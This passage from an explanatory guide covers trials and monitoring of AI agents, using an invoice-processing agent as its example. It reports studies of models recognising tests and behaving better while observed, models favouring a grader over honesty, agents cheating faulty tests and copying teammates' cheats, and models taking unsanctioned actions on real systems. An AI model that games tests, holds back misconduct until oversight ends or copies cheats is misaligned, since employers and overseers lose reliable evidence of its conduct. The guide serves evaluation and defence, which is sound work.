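These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows what share of agents is strategic or how often such agents would reveal themselves. The incentive model suggests which rows are realistic. In its example, the 90% row is about the best a trial can achieve when the agent fully knows how it will be reviewed. The 20% row corresponds to the agent that expects reviewers to catch 5% of misconduct when they actually catch 80%.

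A longer trial may not reveal a strategic agent. If such an agent decided afresh each month, with a 90% chance of behaving well, ten clean months would lower the probability that the agent is strategic from 5% to 1.8%. But if 90% of strategic agents always wait for the review to end, the probability stays at 4.5% however long the trial lasts. A long enough run of representative work eventually reveals even rare accidental failures, but not misbehaviour that an agent is holding back until the review ends.

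The assumption that all other agents pass cleanly is also generous. An honest agent can make a mistake that looks like misconduct, such as paying for goods that the warehouse rejected. If only 80% of honest agents get through a month without such a mistake, a clean record raises the probability that an agent is strategic from 5% to 5.6%, because strategic agents are then more likely than honest ones to have a clean record. A clean month is therefore not proof of good character, although this does not justify preferring a careless agent.

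### Whether models recognise tests

An agent can save its good behaviour for a trial only if something distinguishes the trial from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real chats and agent sessions. Each model read a record and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark or a live system. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

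Li and colleagues summarise the scores with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a model gives two planted invoices scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and two real ones scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a planted invoice with a real one, and the planted one has the higher score in three, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect sorting gives 1.

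Values for the 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. All three companies have since released newer models, which may well do better. Agent work may also be easier to recognise than chat. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite, found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

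A model that can tell records of tests from records of real use when asked may never consider whether it is being tested while it posts invoices. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on how often models would recognise a test unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly. They didn't measure whether models act differently when they recognise a test.

The answers also depended on the question. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about records from GDPval, a test of professional tasks. When asked about the motive behind the exchange, it nearly always chose a practical task over a measurement of its performance, but when asked about the exchange's origin, it usually pointed to a test. Both answers are reasonable, since GDPval tasks are realistic and also come from a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests that evaluation awareness is better understood as several loosely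 related phenomena than as one property that a model has or lacks.

A model's internal activity can also differ between tests and real use without its outputs mentioning the difference. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models, whose internal activity researchers can read directly. In each model, a simple measure of that activity distinguished honesty-test questions from real users' messages, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of the network. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. The internal measure correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether an output showed awareness.

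The internal measure may partly reflect the differences in style and subject between the honesty questions and users' messages. These models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Still, logs with no mention of a test aren't enough for the manufacturer to conclude that its agent mistook the trial for ordinary work.

### Whether recognising a test changes conduct

A model's recognition that it is being evaluated matters only if it changes the model's conduct. The simplest way to test this is to tell the model that it is being evaluated. *Value Leakage* (2026) used a task in which a model's own values can bias its answers. When the researchers began each prompt with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, the models mentioned evaluation more often and their bias fell sharply. This resembles what happened when an experimenter walked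 in on Klehe and Anderson's students, although the note may just have worked as an instruction to be careful.

*Xeno-Interpretability* describes work by Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025), who edited models' written reasoning and tested the models for covert actions, meaning actions that a model conceals from the people it works for. Explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them.

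A more direct method is steering, in which researchers push a model's internal activity towards or away from a pattern associated with tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its code in tests but not in real use. Steering it towards real use made it add fewer type hints in tests. According to the same paper, Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering other models had effects that varied in size and even in direction.

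According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests of their conduct, including tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in that model, but the rate rose to roughly 8% when its researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with tests. This steering may have caused some of the rise by damaging the model. Heidari and colleagues got empty answers from one model when they steered it too hard. Even so, an evaluator who relied on the original 0% would probably have been too optimistic.

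Agents don't always behave better when they think they are being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were doing security exercises and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. An agent that mistakes real systems for simulated ones may do things it would otherwise avoid, because nothing appears to be at stake. The models had been asked to hack, so these incidents are a poor guide to how often an invoice agent would misbehave, but the manufacturer should not describe a live ledger as a practice one.

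Good conduct can be hard to interpret, as a dispute about another incident shows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the newer models realised they were being tested. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the exercise, so repeating it can't show which is right.

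Newer models don't seem to be growing less aware that they are being tested. Anthropic had a model judge transcripts of its safety audits, using readings from inside the tested model. The judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic published little about whether that awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Without that information, an employer can't use the 43% figure to correct a trial result.

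Together, the experiments show that recognising a test can change what a model does, often for the better while the test lasts. They don't show how large the change is in general, so it would be a mistake to apply the 8% from Sonnet 4.5 to another model in another job.

### Agents that work for the grader

An agent can behave differently after a trial without having planned to. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's output, and training reinforces whatever scored well. A model can learn to aim for the grader's approval instead of what its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model and a faithful one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

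Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. All the copies then did coding tasks that they could complete by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor to be honest.

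| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

An employer that saw the late version only when it believed the grader wanted honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time, and might have called it trustworthy. When it believed the opposite about the grader, it kept its promise 13% of the time, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty.

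These were unfinished versions of the model, and companies add safety training before they release one. But the pattern extended beyond promises to coding style, where the model also sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which a model tried to keep its misconduct from looking suspicious to a checker.

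A clerk who reviews the invoice agent's work is a grader in this sense. A reward-seeking agent would do well at whatever it expects the clerk to check. Once the clerk stops checking, the agent has no approval to seek, and the trial gives little evidence of what it will do instead. The incentive model applies only to a reward-seeker that uses approval to get something else later. One that seeks approval for its own sake has no such later goal, but its trial record can still be misleading.

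The manufacturer can't easily retrain a model on invented documents, but it can try a rough version of the experiment. It could tell one copy of the agent that clerks will check the amounts in the ledger, and another that they will check the discrepancy reports. Both copies would process the same invoices, and clerks would check everything. Suppose the reports have a 4% error rate when the agent expects clerks to check them and 15% when it expects clerks to check the amounts. The manufacturer should then expect the reports to get worse when it stops checking them.

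A sensible clerk might also read the announcement as a hint about what matters most. To reduce this problem, both copies should get the same written instructions that reports and amounts matter equally. Finding no difference would be less informative than finding one. Højmark and colleagues avoided putting the grader's preferences in the prompt partly because a capable model might recognise the set-up as a test. They show GPT-5.5 recognising this and choosing the code that users preferred.

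### Why real work helps, and what it doesn't hide

The best argument for a trial over a test is that the agent does real work. A model may recognise a benchmark by its tidy records or invented company names, but a trial is already deployment, so the model won't find such signs in an ordinary supplier invoice. The experiments on test recognition therefore probably overstate the problem for an agent doing live work.

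However, an agent can know that an invoice is real and also that a clerk will read its entry. It may see signs of a trial, such as instructions that mention one, an approval step after every posting, or access that expires on the last day of the month. In a shadow trial, it may also see that its postings never reach the ledger. In the incentive model, the agent's behaviour depends on the probability that someone catches misconduct, whether or not the work is real.

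People on probation know they are on probation, and an employer can't run a fair trial without telling them. An agent has only the information that its configuration and surroundings provide, and the employer controls much of that, which is an advantage over human hiring. The manufacturer can leave the word "trial" out of the instructions and enforce the expiry date in the login system, where the agent doesn't see it. Removing every sign of a trial is harder. If the trial includes 100 planted invoices, all with round amounts, a capable model may detect the pattern.

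### Tests built from records of real use

Another way to make a test look like real use is to build it from records of past work. OpenAI designed its simulation method, in which a new model writes the next reply in an old conversation, partly for this purpose. Williams and colleagues applied it to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They found that models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in the simulations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

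Realism also seems to have improved the forecasts. When a new model replaced an old one and the frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases. OpenAI's collection of deliberately difficult prompts was right in 54%, barely better than chance. Public chat records also worked, though less well, so an outside evaluator doesn't necessarily need a company's private logs.

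Traces of the older model weaken such simulations. Li and colleagues found that models classify conversations differently depending on which company's model wrote the earlier replies, and the difference remained after the researchers replaced the last nine messages. This finding is about finished conversations, so it doesn't show that models would behave differently in a simulation. An invoice replay could contain more obvious clues. If the agent can see today's date and every invoice fell due last year, it has good reason to suspect a test.

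Some developers now check how realistic their tests are. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being in a test during safety tests and during real use. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), where the model sometimes remarked on the attempt. The comparison counts only what the model wrote, so Heidari and colleagues' finding about unspoken recognition makes it less reassuring.

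Either the task or the software around it can reveal that a model is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separated the two. AISI researchers summarised tasks from logs of their colleagues' sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent, and ran those tasks in their test software. This let them compare real tasks in their original setting with the same kind of task in an artificial one. If a model becomes suspicious only in the artificial setting, writing better tasks won't help.

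The manufacturer can use the same idea for its planted invoices. It can copy real discrepancies from last year, change the names, dates and amounts, and send the invoices through the usual mailbox. Before the trial, it can ask a separate copy of the agent's model to rate how likely each of these 100 invoices and 2,000 real ones is to be planted. Asking the agent on trial would reveal to it that some invoices are fake.

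An AUROC near 0.5 would mean the model can't tell the planted invoices from the real ones, even when asked. With this many invoices, chance typically moves the result by about 0.03, so 0.53 would be no cause for concern. If it were 0.90, someone should find out what gives the planted invoices away and make new ones.

### Acting without certainty

An AI developer can examine a model far more closely than a buyer can, but even that doesn't settle whether the model is behaving strategically. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, but listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

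METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

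The review concerned catastrophes, so the manufacturer can't use it to estimate how likely an agent is to write careless reports when nobody reads them. Its reasoning still applies to the smaller decision of whether to accept the agent. If the director can't rule out strategic behaviour, the case for accepting the agent has to rest mainly on how little harm it could do. Payment limits and a phone call to the supplier before any change of bank details work equally well whether or not the agent's good conduct was for show.

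The manufacturer can also avoid creating a moment when it becomes safe to misbehave. Every entry the agent posts could pass through the same approval tool from the first day. During the trial, clerks would read every entry before approving it. Afterwards they would read a random tenth, and the tool would approve the others after a similar delay. If the agent can't tell which entries a clerk reads, the tenth month will look the same to it as the first. An agent with memory might still notice that corrections have become rarer, so clerks should keep sending some corrections.

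Random review also deters some misconduct. If clerks read a tenth of entries and catch 90% of the misconduct in those they read, *d* is 0.09. With *V* at 10, this deters an agent that would gain less than 0.9 from misconduct, but not one that would gain 1. The manufacturer can deter misconduct with larger gains by having clerks read every large payment and a random tenth of the rest.

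## Performance drift after acceptance

Performance can drift in two ways after the trial. The agent may start making more mistakes than it used to, which clerks might notice six months later if they keep reading a random tenth of its entries. The ranking of the candidates may also change, so that a different one becomes the better choice.

The average error rate and the test's correlation with accuracy can change independently, as the ten clerks who took the manufacturer's invoice test illustrate. If all ten halve their errors as they gain experience, the average falls from 11 per 1,000 invoices to 5.5, but their ranking stays the same and test scores still correlate with accuracy at 0.33. If clerk C and clerk I swap error counts instead, so that clerk C makes 20 errors per 1,000 and clerk I makes 2, the average stays at 11 but the correlation drops from 0.33 to −0.32.

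With one agent at work, the finance director will mostly notice changes in how well that agent performs, and can more easily miss a change in how it ranks against the other candidates. If the supplier of the agent that came second in the trial releases a new model, that agent may overtake the accepted one, even though the accepted one makes as many mistakes as before.

### Whether early results go out of date

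*Adding a Dimension* (Hulin, Henry and Noon, 1990) covers 54 sequences in which a test predicted people's performance at three or more later times. Validity declined over time in 44 of them, and it fell by an average of 0.15 across all 54. If a work sample with a validity of 0.33 lost that much, it would be about as informative as an unstructured interview.

They also collected 23 sequences in which people's performance on one occasion predicted their performance of the same kind later. The correlation declined in all 23.

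Range restriction or noisier measurement at the later dates could explain part of such a decline. When Hulin and colleagues corrected for these problems, the decline usually became steeper. But only 14 of the 54 sequences had enough data to correct for both, and they leave the size of the decline unclear. The mean corrected decline was 0.60, or 0.45 without the two most extreme sequences, and the median was 0.29.

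Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*, objected that few of the studies followed people in real jobs, that correlations between repeated performances have little to do with whether a hiring test loses validity, and that the rules for including studies left out a large body of relevant hiring data.

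The objection about real jobs is serious, because the shortest prediction study lasted eight minutes. The objection about repeated performances matters less to an employer that runs trials, since a trial is an early performance used to predict later ones. It seems safe to conclude that early results lose some of their predictive value over time, but not to apply any of these figures to a particular job.

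The decline may happen because people change or because the job does. *The Estimation of Incremental Validity in an Employment Setting* (Peterson, Hanson and Wolfe, 1996) describes evidence from American colleges, where aptitude tests predicted first-year grades better than fourth-year grades, even when students took the test in their fourth year. If the students' abilities had changed, the late test should have predicted the late grades best. Apparently the work had changed, and good grades in the fourth year depended on other things.

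In a laboratory experiment that Hulin and colleagues discuss, a test taken after practice predicted late performance better than one taken before, so people's abilities probably change too. An agent with a fixed configuration can't improve with practice, but it can still lose its lead over other agents if the work changes.

### How quickly a ranking decays

Suppose workers' performance in each quarter correlates at 0.8 with their performance in the next, and depends directly only on the quarter before. The correlations then multiply, so results two quarters apart correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and results four quarters apart correlate at 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

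Psychologists call this pattern a simplex. It arises when the amount a worker improves or declines is unrelated to their starting level. According to Peterson and colleagues, college grades calculated separately for each year roughly fit the pattern.

Real data never fit exactly, partly because of measurement error. Error lowers every correlation, but it doesn't build up from quarter to quarter as real change does. If the quarterly figures have a reliability of 0.85, an observed correlation of 0.80 between adjacent quarters corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.94. Over four quarters, the observed correlation is 0.94⁴ × 0.85, or about 0.67.

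A stable component also limits how far the correlation can fall. Suppose half the variance in performance comes from stable qualities and half from a changing part that correlates at 0.6 from one quarter to the next. Adjacent quarters still correlate at 0.8, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 is 0.8, but the correlation never falls below 0.5, however far apart the quarters are.

| Quarters apart | Only adjacent quarters linked | Half the variance stable |
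|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

An employer that compared only adjacent quarters couldn't tell these two situations apart. After two years, though, early results would be nearly worthless in one and still useful in the other.

Evidence from jobs suggests that performance has a stable component. Sturman, Cheramie and Cashen (2005), in *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency*, combined studies that measured the same employees' performance repeatedly. The correlations fell as the gap between measurements grew, but levelled off above zero. After separating real change from noise, Sturman and colleagues estimated stability over one year at between 0.67 and 0.85, depending on the job and the type of measure, which is well above 0.41 even at the low end.

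The measures were quite noisy, with reliability ranging from 0.83 for subjective measures in simple jobs to 0.50 for objective measures in complex ones. If a job had a stability of 0.67 and a reliability of 0.50, results from two different years would correlate at only about 0.34, and much of the apparent change in workers' rankings would be due to chance.

Not everyone's performance changes in the same direction. In *Dynamic Criteria and the Measurement of Change*, Hofmann, Jacobs and Baratta found that individual insurance salespeople's results followed systematic trends, which differed from person to person. A manager who averages a year of someone's results can miss that they have been getting worse since March.

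### Learning a job and keeping it up

The psychologist Kevin Murphy proposed in 1989 that workers alternate between two stages. In the transition stage, they are learning a new job or new duties, and their performance depends heavily on mental ability. In the maintenance stage, they do work they already know well, and motivation and personality matter more. For example, a clerk who has processed invoices for years returns to the transition stage when the company replaces its ledger software.

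In jobs of medium complexity, performance rises with experience for about five years, so a trial may cover only the period when someone is still learning. Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986) analysed four studies of such jobs, with 1,474 people in total. They found that experience substantially increased job knowledge and had a smaller direct effect on performance in job sample tests, at least where workers averaged around two to three years of experience and differed a good deal in how much they had. A six-month tryout in such a job could favour someone who learns fast but is bored by the second year over someone who starts slowly and becomes excellent.

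The people who configure an invoice agent go through something like these stages, even though the agent itself won't get bored. In the first weeks they rewrite its instructions, add tools and correct its misunderstandings, and later they move on to other projects. If someone edits the instructions every few days, the trial measures that person's work as much as the agent's. The manufacturer should use the early weeks for these adjustments, then freeze the configuration and count only the invoices processed after that.

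### What can change an agent's work

An agent with a fixed configuration may well perform more consistently than a person, whose work can vary with illness or a new manager. If the agent's results do change, the employer has fairly few causes to check.

A new model version is the most drastic change after acceptance, and it may amount to a new hire. The product can keep its name and login while a different model does the work. *Humanity's First Exam* found that GPT-6 Astra lost little accuracy at a low effort setting while its successor lost a lot, so an employer can't assume that an update keeps the old model's strengths.

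Editing the instructions can matter as much. Patel and colleagues describe a system that classifies the condition of industrial equipment. Its rate of agreement with a separate rule-based check rose from 0.68 to 0.91 after the prompt was redesigned, and they attribute the gain to the prompt rather than the model.

A single sentence in an agent's instructions can also do harm. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, which Vaid counts as cheating. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, agents in a team with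 no earlier work to look at cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence accurately described how the system worked, and a manager might easily add it to be helpful.

Accumulated memory can carry a bad habit from one task to the next. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents saw an accepted cheat on one problem and then got a new problem in the same conversation. On the new problem, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen a cheat. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. An employer that lets its agent keep short notes instead of its whole history may avoid most of this carry-over, though the evidence comes from one kind of task.

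The work can also change while the configuration stays fixed. The model for detecting kidney obstructions, for example, lost all its accuracy when the infants' ages and the image format changed.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A trial of one agent can't reveal drift caused by contact with other agents. Vaid put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's submitted code and whether the system had accepted it. The model used for most of the experiments, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

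The effect of a single accepted cheat varied among other models. The share of agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't show that one company's models are immune.

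Agents may copy a teammate's cheat because the word "accepted" works as permission, or because the teammate's code shows them how to pass a test that code can't pass without cheating. The experiments support both explanations. When a note in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label matters. But most agents still copied the cheat, which supports the second explanation.

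This makes rejecting bad work a weaker safeguard than one would expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of 172 agents that saw them then cheated. A warning worked better if it came before the system had accepted anything. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A message from one honest agent about the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second message to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

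Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the habit doesn't always last.

Researchers planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, and every task contained a test that honest work couldn't pass. Invoice work seldom includes such a test, but it can come close. Suppose an invoice can't be closed in the ledger while it has an unresolved discrepancy, and one agent discovers that it can get around this by changing the quantity in the warehouse record. If other agents consult past entries for guidance, they will find that method next to the word "posted". When a clerk discovers such an entry, the manufacturer should correct the ledger, but it should also remove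 the entry from anything other agents read and tell them that the method is forbidden.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can also do worse in a team without copying anything bad. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents that used the same model.

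Across the five models, programs written by single agents caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than programs written by teams. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the gap shrank to about four points.

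The gap depended heavily on the model version. Teams' catch rate was about one point lower than single agents' with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, and 59 points lower with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. On another task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company that updates the model behind a team of agents can't predict the effect from how well the new model performs alone or how well the team performs on another task.

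Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was for the manager agent to write a document setting out what the whole system had to achieve, and for one programmer to act as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work.

These results come from tasks where the agents had to sacrifice either safety or money, so they show how teams make such trade-offs rather than how often teams make mistakes. All the models were Anthropic's, and the link to diffusion of responsibility was weaker for the recommender. Still, the pattern is familiar in offices. If one agent reads the invoices, another matches them to orders and a third posts them, each can do its part correctly while none of them notices that the month's payments are twice the usual total.

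A solo trial can't show what an agent does after seeing others' shortcuts, or whether it still checks the final result when no one is assigned to. An agent that will work in a team therefore needs a trial with that team. The manufacturer should make one agent or clerk responsible for the whole ledger, and plant at least one bad entry marked as accepted to see whether the others copy it.

### Watching the accepted agent

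After acceptance, the manufacturer can have the agent process the same 300 invoices every week in a copy of the ledger and use a program to score the work. The invoices should include hard cases, such as rejected goods and changed bank details. Running the test several times before acceptance will show how much the scores vary by chance. Nobody should use these invoices to improve the agent's instructions, because the agent might then get better only at those 300.

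Repeat tasks stay the same, so they can't show whether the real invoices have changed. Clerks therefore also need to review a random sample of live work. Comparing the agent's results on the repeat tasks and the live work narrows down the cause of a decline.

| Repeat tasks | Live work | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Model version, instructions, tools or memory |
| Steady | Worse | New kinds of invoice, less help from clerks, or other agents |
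| Worse | Steady | Hard cases that the live sample rarely includes |

If the agent's memory may be causing the drift, the manufacturer can run the repeat tasks twice, once with the agent's current notes and once with its notes from the day of acceptance, a comparison an employer can't make with a human clerk.

The grader can drift as well. If a language model marks the agent's discrepancy reports and the supplier updates that model, the marks may change while the reports stay the same. Patel and colleagues point out that detecting this requires a check that doesn't depend on the grader. The manufacturer could keep 100 old reports that clerks have marked and have the model mark them again each month.

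For live work, someone has to decide in advance how many mistakes are too many. Suppose the manufacturer expects 12 mistakes per 1,000 invoices under everyday conditions, and clerks read a random 200 of the month's 2,000 entries. They will find 2.4 mistakes on average, but the number will vary. The chance of finding exactly *k* is

C(200, *k*) × 0.012ᵏ × 0.988²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* invoices from 200. Adding this up for *k* from 0 to 5 gives 0.965. If the manufacturer investigates whenever clerks find six or more mistakes, an unchanged agent will therefore set off a false alarm in 3.5% of months.

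| Mistakes that trigger an investigation | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance of noticing a doubled error rate in one month | Same, for a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 3.5% | 34.6% | 35% | 73% |
| 7 or more | 1.1% | 12.5% | 21% | 58% |
| 8 or more | 0.3% | 3.7% | 11% | 43% |

A threshold of six seems best here, since a false alarm only means more checking. After an alarm, clerks could read another 600 entries from the same month, which would take about 35 hours at three and a half minutes each. An unchanged agent would average 7.2 mistakes in those entries and make 13 or more about 3% of the time, compared with about 68% for an agent whose error rate had doubled. If the manufacturer restricts the agent only when it fails both checks, the chance of restricting an unchanged agent is little more than 1% a year.

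The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. Since an agent's mistakes tend to cluster by supplier, false alarms will be somewhat more common than the table shows. An alarm caused by one supplier's new layout is still useful, because someone should fix that problem.

Serious mistakes need a different rule. One payment for goods the warehouse rejected should be enough to suspend the agent's right to pay until someone finds out why.

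### When to hold a new trial

The manufacturer can decide at acceptance which changes will require a new trial and how large each trial should be. For changes it makes itself or knows about in advance, this is better than waiting for an alarm.

| Change | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All repeat tasks, and a replay of last year's invoices | A full trial month |
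| Edited instructions or a new tool | All repeat tasks | Clerks read every entry for a week |
| New permission or higher payment limit | Planted cases that use it | Clerks approve each use until enough clean cases have built up |
| New type of invoice | Planted examples of that type | A trial month for those invoices only |
| Other agents that share its records | A test with the whole team | Clerks read every entry for a week |

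The new trial uses the original pass standard unless the director has a reason, written down beforehand, to change it. Each test should also compare the agent with the configuration the director accepted, rather than last month's. If each monthly edit adds half a mistake per 1,000 invoices, no comparison with the previous month will look alarming, but after a year the agent will make six more mistakes per 1,000.

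The manufacturer will eventually need to update, because suppliers withdraw old models and newer ones are often better. It can ask its supplier for a fixed model version and for notice before withdrawing it, then give the replacement a shadow trial while the old model still does the work. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the manufacturer should run some of the repeat tasks every day.

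Under these rules, if a company edits its agent's instructions every week, clerks will have to read every entry all year, and the agent will save them very little work. Saving up the edits and making them once a quarter would reduce the full review to four weeks a year.
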